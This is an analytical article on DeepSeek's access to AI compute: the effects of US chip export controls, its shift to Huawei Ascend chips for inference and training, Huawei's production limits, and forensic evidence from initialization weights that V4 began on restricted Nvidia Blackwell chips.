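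Moonshot's estimate suggests that its 2025 release is weak evidence that the controls were ineffective. Until November 2026, the rules let companies avoid the shortage at home by renting chips abroad. A company that relied mainly on its own data centres, as DeepSeek did, would have felt the shortage sooner. However, Moonshot had an interest in making the new restrictions sound damaging, since the Commerce Department was still accepting comments on them.

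### Other reasons for the delay

DeepSeek was also under less pressure than most of its competitors to release a new base model. It had no outside investors in 2025, only High-Flyer, and Liang had told 36Kr that the company was not looking for funding and cared more about research than products. Because it did not have to show progress to raise money every year, DeepSeek could keep working on V4 until it was satisfied. This fits how it tested the methods it published that year, starting with small models.

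But DeepSeek released seven updates in nine months, so it did have an interest in shipping. The lack of pressure is at most a reason why it could tolerate a delay.

Pressure to use Chinese chips is a more specific explanation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, in a story CNBC repeated, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's processors and that the company had postponed R2, planned for May, after struggling to train it on them. If the report is correct, DeepSeek tried to produce a major new model in 2025 rather than simply settling for updates, but it could not obtain enough chips that it could train on reliably.

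The US controls contributed to that problem, because Beijing wanted domestic chips partly to protect Chinese companies from American restrictions. But Chinese officials also chose to discourage purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to allow them, and DeepSeek could have trained the model on Nvidia chips from the start, using the stock that Patel and colleagues described. The controls are probably the main reason DeepSeek's models were smaller than the best American ones. The attempt to switch hardware contributed at least as much as the controls did to the lack of a new base model in 2025.

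### Whether the controls worked slowly or backfired

In January 2025, many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2025) that the controls introduced under President Biden might need another year or two to show their effect. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* said that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories still depended on American hardware.

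The harm from chip controls was plausibly delayed because chips last for years. DeepSeek was still running its service on H800s in September 2025, almost two years after Nvidia stopped selling them to China. During that time, American companies moved to the B200, which has 2.3 times the H800's processing performance. A ban on new purchases therefore does little harm at first, but more each year as competitors replace their hardware and demand grows.

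News from late 2026 is consistent with this. In November, DeepSeek reportedly limited free users of its chatbot to save scarce compute. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that it cut off long conversations and that users noticed daily caps and a maximum input length. Sparse attention had made such long requests much cheaper to serve a year earlier, so demand had evidently outgrown the saving. But the limits don't prove that the controls caused the shortage, because Amazon, which could buy as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia would sell it, was also short of capacity in 2026.

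Huang has long argued that the controls hurt the United States by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which can use the revenue to improve its next chip. The developer also adapts its software to the supplier's chips, so it has less reason to return to Nvidia later. In May 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

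Huang has a financial interest in this argument, but others accept at least part of it. Experts told AFP in November 2026 that the latest restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term and giving Beijing more reason to speed up its own production (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). The controls can slow DeepSeek for several years and still leave Huawei with more customers than it would have without them.

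By 2026, selling more chips seemed unlikely to keep China dependent on Nvidia, contrary to what Huang's argument implies. The United States licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s that year, but Beijing held most of them back even though Chinese companies wanted more compute. Huang could reply that three years of controls had already convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American suppliers. But Washington could not easily change their minds by approving more sales.

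## DeepSeek's move towards Huawei chips

DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in May 2025. It missed that date mainly because it could not train the model on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, 14 August 2025). Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that, after R1 came out, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia's chips. Training ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

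Even with Huawei engineers on site to help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips* lists the newspaper's general complaints about Ascend, any of which could ruin a training run: the chips were unstable, the connections between them were slower than Nvidia's, and the software was worse.

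Raw speed was apparently a smaller problem. A month earlier, Huawei had introduced the CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Huawei said the system could do more calculations per second than Nvidia's GB200 system, although it used far more power.

The account of R2 relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders couldn't check it against the model because DeepSeek released nothing by that name in 2025. But it fits what DeepSeek did next. The company ran its models on Ascend chips long before it reportedly planned to train a new base model on them. If the account is right, investors never saw the 2025 release most likely to unsettle them again.

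### Why training is harder to move than inference

To train a base model, a developer splits the data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how its share should change the model's weights. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the combined update arrives, so one slow chip or connection delays them all.

Breakdowns have a similar effect. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average, and each failure stops the run. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would stop about every 21 hours, or roughly 60 times during the 54-day first stage of V3's training. If the chips failed four times as often, the cluster would stop about every five hours. After each stop, the developer has to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

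Inference tolerates chip failures better than training does because separate groups of chips serve separate customers, so if one group fails, the others keep working. It also depends less on arithmetic and more on memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell product, does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training.

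Software is another obstacle. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, and DeepSeek had also tuned its training code to the H800. Ascend chips have different cores and use Huawei's own software, CANN, so DeepSeek had to redo much of this work. Training requires more rewritten code than inference, and more can go wrong, because it needs the calculations that trace errors back to the weights as well as those that produce an answer.

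The Ascend 910C also does not directly support FP8, the compact 8-bit number format DeepSeek uses to train its models. To run a finished model on the 910C, DeepSeek had to convert the weights to 8-bit integers only once. Training would have needed a substitute for FP8 at every step, which may have contributed to the trouble with R2. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8.

Post-training, the last stage of training, is easier to move to Huawei chips than the first stage because it consists mostly of the model writing practice answers, which is inference. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model, adjusting all of its weights. A team led by Huawei did the work, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

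Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it has also completed the first stage on Chinese chips. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them, with no failure serious enough to make it go back to an earlier version. Cunningham estimates that the run took 33 days and about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's first stage. Meituan did not name the chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Outsiders cannot verify the claim of a smooth run. If it is broadly true, Chinese chips were good enough to train a large base model by mid-2026, though LongCat performed well below the best models.

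### What DeepSeek runs on Ascend

DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, and Huawei announced the same day that its whole range of large Ascend systems could run the model. The two companies had worked together before the release, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited amount of V4 traffic until the second half of the year, when it expected more Ascend 950 hardware. V4 also ran on Nvidia and AMD systems. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks its performance on all three companies' systems from the day of release.

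Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Huawei did not specify which stage, and Cunningham found no proof that it was the first stage. He thought DeepSeek still reserved Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs, which is consistent with the evidence that it used restricted Blackwell chips.

On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of much of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips, including tools for multiplying matrices (DeepGEMM), moving data between chips (DeepEP) and computing attention (FlashMLA). It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes the release as part of a trade. Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek,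 which has leading models, cannot buy enough compute.

DeepSeek followed this on 20 October by releasing DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the production code for running V4.1 Flash, a later version of the smaller V4 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Shares linked to Huawei rose in China the next day (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026).

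DeepSeek supported the claim with figures from two hours of operation. The average request contained about 98,000 input tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens per second. One Ascend chip would need about three seconds to read 98,000 new tokens at the speeds DeepSeek has published, so the quick start is largely due to caching, which covered most of the input. DeepSeek chose the two hours, and the figures do not show what share of its traffic runs on Ascend.

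The claim is plausible, however. In a private talk with investors that leaked in July, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, and mentioned the 950 series. Cunningham calculates that a fleet of this size could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran V4 Flash. He estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting users of the free chatbot. Even the smaller Huawei fleet of last summer could therefore have handled most of the paid demand.

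### How Ascend compares with Nvidia in use

DeepSeek's documentation for DeepInfer charts how many tokens per second each chip generates. The table shows the values for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B200, which a columnist for the Chinese technology site TMTPost read off these charts in *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* (roughly, "5.7 times apart in hardware, only 2.7 times in tests").

| Requests per chip at once | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
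|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

On paper, the Ascend 950DT has about 18% of the B200's speed in 8-bit calculations and half its memory speed. With only eight requests at once, neither chip has enough work to use its full power, and good software can make the 950DT nearly as fast. The B200's lead grows with more requests because it can use more of its power. When reading a prompt rather than writing an answer, the 950DT runs at about 37% of the B200's speed, regardless of the number of requests.

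The 93% figure has little practical value, because a company that served so few customers per chip would waste most of its hardware. The columnist compared the 138 tokens per second in DeepSeek's production figures with the charts and inferred that DeepSeek handles about 64 requests per chip. At that load, it would need about 2.1 Ascends to replace each B200. Liang reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia B-series chip, which looks cautious for inference. For training, 16,000 Ascends would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s by Cunningham's ratio.

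Shan and Patel directly tested a different version, the 950PR. Fetching a small piece of data from memory took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks running side by side and 182 with 56. With 64 tasks, it took 391 nanoseconds, apparently because the chip has only 56 cores for this work, so the other eight tasks had to wait for a second round. To get full speed, programmers have to divide the work to fit the number of cores.

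That number varies from one Ascend 950 to another. Only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks that Huawei receives meet its target specification. Shan and Patel found that Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, while Nvidia grades only the processors. This lets Huawei sell more of what it makes, but it probably also makes the chips harder to program for. Some of the variants may exist only for testing.

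Observers disagree about how good Huawei's software has become. Shan and Patel call its ecosystem mature, and Wccftech reports that Chinese buyers told Reuters the 950PR was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA than earlier Huawei chips. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software platform, far less mature than CUDA. The answer may depend on the user, since DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels and most companies do not.

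### How many chips Huawei can make

DeepSeek is limited more by how many chips Huawei can make than by how fast each one is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Because each Ascend is also slower, Huawei's total computing power would equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed (TB per second) | Estimated output in 2026 |
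|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | up to 144 GB | 4.0 | 320,000 |

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. US controls also cover HBM, and Chinese manufacturers make little of it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified it as the bottleneck in September 2025. Huawei got around the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR, which is adequate for processing prompts. It saved its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating answers and to training.

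Huawei has also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its 910C chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. After that, its output will depend much more on Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### New money and a larger data centre

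In 2024 Liang was not looking for outside funding. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside financing, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), reportedly at a valuation of about $52 billion. Within weeks it was planning another round at about $74 billion. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused the second round, and that Liang was frustrated that his talk to investors had become public.

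Much of the money could go into Ascend chips. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, an article on the German site Hardwareluxx, that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. The data centre would reportedly be in Inner Mongolia and hold 160,000 of the chips. At the price of about $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, the chips alone would cost $3.2 billion, or 43% of the June financing. DeepSeek would also need half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, when other Chinese companies want them too.

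The two reported sizes, 160,000 chips and a gigawatt, do not match well. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's current large systems draw about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 160,000 would draw about 230 megawatts, and a gigawatt would power nearly 700,000. Newer chips may each need more power, or the 160,000 may be only the first phase.

Even the smaller figure would greatly increase DeepSeek's computing capacity. A 950DT has about half the calculating speed of an H100, so 160,000 of them would match roughly 80,000 H100s on paper. That is almost three times the capacity of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate in early 2025. At the 30% efficiency that Huawei reported for one of its own training runs, the 950DTs could repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4 in about 120 uninterrupted days. Cunningham assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress only 40% to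 75% of the time, so the training would take between five and ten months.

### Training chips and V5

Liang told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. That schedule is realistic for the 950DT. In June, Huawei said its cloud business would deploy the chip in August, ahead of the original plan. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported the announcement and said DeepSeek would probably be among the first users.

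In early November, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek would train its next base model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to several unnamed industry sources quoted by STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware. The planned training run may be months away, and DeepSeek reportedly had a similar plan for R2.

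DeepSeek is also planning for chips after the 950. Two people told The Information that it was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*). Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek was hiring engineers to develop its own chip, which would make it less dependent on both Huawei and Nvidia. In September, Huawei brought forward its next Ascend generation by several quarters, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and perhaps by 2027.

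R1 led investors to fear in January 2025 that AI would need fewer chips. A successful V5 trained on Ascend would threaten Nvidia in a different way, by suggesting that Chinese companies could buy their chips elsewhere. But Nvidia had few sales left to lose in China once it stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips there.

Huawei could probably supply enough chips for one such run. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the first stage of training for a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, using about seven times V3's training compute, in roughly 49 days. His estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days, depending on efficiency and the time lost to failures. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it has not disclosed the earlier number. The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, so DeepSeek would have to keep the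 cluster for much of a year.

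## The evidence that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips

DeepSeek was apparently using Nvidia's Blackwell chips while it prepared its models to run on Huawei's. Blackwell was the newest Nvidia generation DeepSeek could have trained on, and exporting it to China requires a US licence. Journalists and American officials had claimed for almost a year that DeepSeek was using Blackwell before a researcher published technical evidence in November 2026. The evidence comes from the weights of V4, the base model DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. It is strong evidence of where those weights began, but it reveals little about how much compute DeepSeek had in 2025.

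### The earlier allegations

In December 2025, The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with Blackwell chips smuggled into China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says (2)* (2025). The chips reportedly numbered in the thousands. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

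Nvidia addressed smuggling but didn't say whether DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips in another country. Its response has also become less convincing. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers containing advanced AI chips, alleging that at least $510 million worth had gone to China illegally, according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). At about $70,000 per Blackwell chip, that would buy roughly 7,300. The case doesn't connect those servers to DeepSeek, but it makes smuggling on the scale The Information described more believable.

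American officials made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot without publishing technical evidence. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in the summer of 2026, citing US intelligence, that Moonshot had gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. His claim is at most indirect evidence about DeepSeek.

When V4 came out, the newsletter ChinaTalk judged in *DeepSeek V4* that the model probably still relied on Nvidia hardware, despite DeepSeek's progress towards using Chinese technology. This was a reasonable guess, but DeepSeek also had Nvidia's Hopper chips, many of which it could have bought lawfully, so testing the allegation required distinguishing Blackwell chips from Hopper ones.

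### How a chip leaves a mark on a model

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* on 12 November 2026. It describes a way to detect the use of Blackwell chips from a model's published weights alone, so the method works on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without the developer's help.

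Every weight needs a starting value before training. Developers take these values from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on one initial number, the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, so developers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A GPU speeds up this job by dividing it among many threads, which are small tasks that run at the same time. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that PyTorch, the training software DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units (which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors) when it fills a large enough table of weights. A chip with more units therefore uses more threads.

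The seed determines each thread's own sequence of numbers. In a simplified version, thread 1 fills the first position in the table, thread 2 fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has placed one number, thread 1 places its second in the next free position, so on a chip with T threads, the second number from thread i lands at position i + T. The table shows which number ends up at position 305,000 on three groups of chips.

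| Chips | Processing units | Threads | Number at position 305,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | Second number from thread 34,664 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | Second number from thread 1,896 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | First number from thread 305,000 |

With the same seed, chips in all three groups use the same sequences but arrange them differently. Anyone who knows the seed and enough of the starting values can work out how many threads the chip used, and therefore which group it belonged to.

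Training then changes most of the weights, some more than others. A model may have weights reserved for words that never appeared in its training data, and these can stay almost exactly at their starting values. The others keep a weak statistical relationship to theirs.

Other researchers have found that a model's starting values leave lasting traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares small models before and after training on about 10 billion tokens. The trained models still matched their own starting versions, even after further training on different data. That experiment identified random seeds rather than chips, and DeepSeek trained even V3 on about 1,500 times as much text, so the result supports only the general principle.

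### Recovering the seed and the chip

DePue did not know which seeds DeepSeek and the other companies had used, so the search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout. It generated the starting values that each combination would have produced and compared them with the surviving traces to find the best match. DePue then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search had not used. A combination that had matched the first weights by luck should fail this test.

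A search this large will always find some chance matches. Statisticians use standard deviations, or sigma, to measure how far a result stands above random variation. For normally distributed noise, the strongest of N chance matches should reach roughly √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion attempts. Unemployment Labs expected it to reach about 8. The strongest evidence for each Blackwell model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test DePue reported reached 20.

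Such high values are possible because a model has so many weights that a trace much too faint to see in any one of them can be unmistakable across the whole model. Among n unrelated pairs of numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With a billion pairs, a correlation of 0.001 would be about 32 sigma above chance.

DePue also ran the recovered settings on real chips. Antipov (2026) reports the results for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (roughly, "Six neural networks gave away a secret their developers chose not to reveal"). On a B300, standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of starting values with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 rows matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

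The most convincing evidence in the work is that 445 rows from a Blackwell chip are identical to those in DeepSeek's published model. Unlike the sigma values, this match does not depend on statistical assumptions.

### Which models matched Blackwell

DePue found that V3 matched Hopper, V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. Four models from other Chinese companies also matched Blackwell. The table includes DePue's estimates of how many chips each training run needed.

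| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips | Chips needed, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Hopper | 2,000–2,500 | – |
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
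| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | – | – |

K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same base model with more post-training, so the six Blackwell models probably represent five separate training runs.

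The two V4 models apparently began on different kinds of Blackwell chip. If so, DeepSeek had access to at least two types of Blackwell system, possibly in different places. The V3 result is less informative because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 active processing units. It is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't rule out Alexandr Wang's January 2025 claim that the company was secretly using H100s.

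The results for other companies make it less likely that the method simply mistakes newer models for Blackwell ones. Earlier models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Hopper, while their newer ones matched Blackwell. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which it posted six weeks before K3, match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. DePue also found only Hopper matches in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, and no Nvidia match in Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other hardware.

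### Error checks and the AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matched the 152-unit layout of the GB200, which Nvidia had named for one phase of the model's training. But with only 24 tests, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level. The check is most useful for DeepSeek's case if many of the 24 models came from Blackwell chips, because the disputed question is whether the method can wrongly identify Blackwell.

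DePue identified one other chip that could produce the same layouts, AMD's MI300X. He confirmed that it places numbers just as Blackwell does when it is set up to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. But AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation. Owen reports that DePue found 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two makers' results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash.

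The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. Even then, the chips would have been restricted, since the MI300X also needs a licence for export to China. The AMD possibility therefore casts more doubt on whether DeepSeek used Nvidia chips than on whether it used restricted ones.

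A developer could presumably also imitate the Blackwell layout in software on another chip, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to make an ordinary model look like the product of restricted hardware. Now that DePue has published the method, a company that wants to hide its use of Blackwell can easily generate its starting weights on a different machine, so future models may be harder to check.

DePue released code and samples of the weights so others can repeat some of the tests. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November. The evidence for V4-Flash is still strong because it combines the search, the physical reproduction and the exclusion of AMD. The evidence for V4-Pro is good but weaker.

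### What the method leaves open

The match identifies the type of chip that created the starting weights. DeepSeek could have created them on Blackwell and then trained the model on other chips, because weights are a file that engineers can copy to another machine. Unemployment Labs concluded that the match supports but does not prove the inference that DeepSeek also trained the model on Blackwell. Some coverage was less careful, including Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, as was DePue's own list of findings, which labels the six models' weights "Blackwell-trained" readings.

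The inference is still reasonable. Developers normally create the starting weights as the first step of the training program, on the cluster that will run it. DeepSeek might have tested the program on a small Blackwell system and moved to Hopper for the full run, but then it would not have used its faster chips for the most demanding part of the work. Starting on Blackwell is also compatible with the reported use of Ascend chips for a later stage.

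The number of chips is much less certain. DePue estimated each model's training compute with the usual formula, then divided it by the work one Blackwell chip would do during the training run at 35% of its maximum speed. DePue assumed a run of two to three months for V4-Pro and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The method gives a good estimate for V3, for which DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 chips, but the length and efficiency of the V4 runs are guesses. The high estimate for V4-Pro is eight times the low one, and DePue expressed little confidence in these figures.

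At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, the best estimate for V4-Pro implies hardware worth $140 million to $175 million. DePue derived the price from a Wall Street Journal report on a data centre in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek could have paid much less if it rented the chips for a few months.

The weights also do not show where the chips were or who owned them, so they cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. The Information alleged smuggling, but Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. Stephen Wu, the founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said the export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", according to China Money Network. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply with the controls while renting chips to a customer in Shenzhen.

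DeepSeek could also have owned Blackwell chips through a foreign subsidiary. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 American officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire the chips this way, and that they had issued guidance to close the gap. DeepSeek could have created V4's starting weights before that guidance without owning any smuggled chips. DePue's results are equally consistent with The Information's account and with a rental contract.

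### The response in Washington

Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips*, reports that the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to chips on 16 November, four days after DePue's report. The report probably did not cause the restrictions, since officials can hardly have written such detailed rules in four days, but DePue's findings fit the problem officials were trying to solve. Under the new threshold, a foreign data centre can supply a Chinese company with about 333 B200s before its chip supplier needs a licence. DePue's estimate for V4-Pro was 2,000 or more.

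The Chinese foreign ministry criticised the rules. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said they infringed the legitimate rights of Chinese companies and disrupted supply chains.

Investigators and lawmakers focused on Nvidia and its customers rather than on DeepSeek. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department on 17 November to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China. The department declined to discuss any investigation, and a person familiar with the matter told NBC News that Nvidia was not itself a target of any national security inquiry. Nvidia's board announced a committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to ChinaTechNews.

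On 1 December, Jensen Huang admitted in an interview with several House committees that some chips had been diverted to China. This was a clear change from Nvidia's reply to The Information a year earlier, but it did not confirm the publication's allegations about DeepSeek.

Three days later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment needs about 2 kilowatts, 2,500 chips for V4-Pro would account for 5 megawatts, or 0.3% of the total. The national estimate is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's share, even if it is right.

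### What Blackwell does to the compute explanation

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell, US controls did not entirely keep it from getting Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Any explanation of DeepSeek's record that assumes it had only old or weakened chips would have to account for this, at least from the start of V4's training. DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro in late April 2026. If the training run took two to three months, it must have begun by late February, and probably earlier, because post-training also takes time. The Information's story would put the first use of Blackwell in 2025.

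However, DeepSeek could have had some Blackwell chips and still faced a serious shortage. The processing performance of 2,500 B200s equals that of about 5,700 H100s, less than 3% of the 200,000-chip cluster that xAI had for Grok 4 in 2025. DeepSeek may have had more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but by DePue's best estimate, its largest known training run was very small by American standards.

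The finding also bears on the dispute over DeepSeek's older chips. Patel and colleagues' estimate included about 20,000 H800s and H100s, which by the same measure could have completed V4-Pro's training run in less than a month. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have needed about half a year. If DeepSeek obtained or rented Blackwell chips, it may have had far fewer Hopper chips available for training than Patel and colleagues believed. But it may instead have wanted Blackwell for its speed and kept the older chips for other work, so this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

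For most of 2025, the method can't easily distinguish Blackwell use from Hopper use. All seven of that year's updates descend from V3's base model, so most of their weights should carry V3's Hopper mark regardless of which chips DeepSeek used for the later training. If DeepSeek had moved to Blackwell in the summer of 2025 but used it only for updates, the results would look much the same as if it had stayed on Hopper.

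When DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it added a new component, the lightning indexer, which presumably needed its own random starting weights. It may be possible to test the indexer for a Blackwell match like the one DePue found in one small part of Kimi K2.7-Code, an otherwise Hopper-era model. A match would show that DeepSeek had access to at least one Blackwell chip by then, though one chip would have done little to relieve a shortage.

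## How share prices responded to later DeepSeek releases

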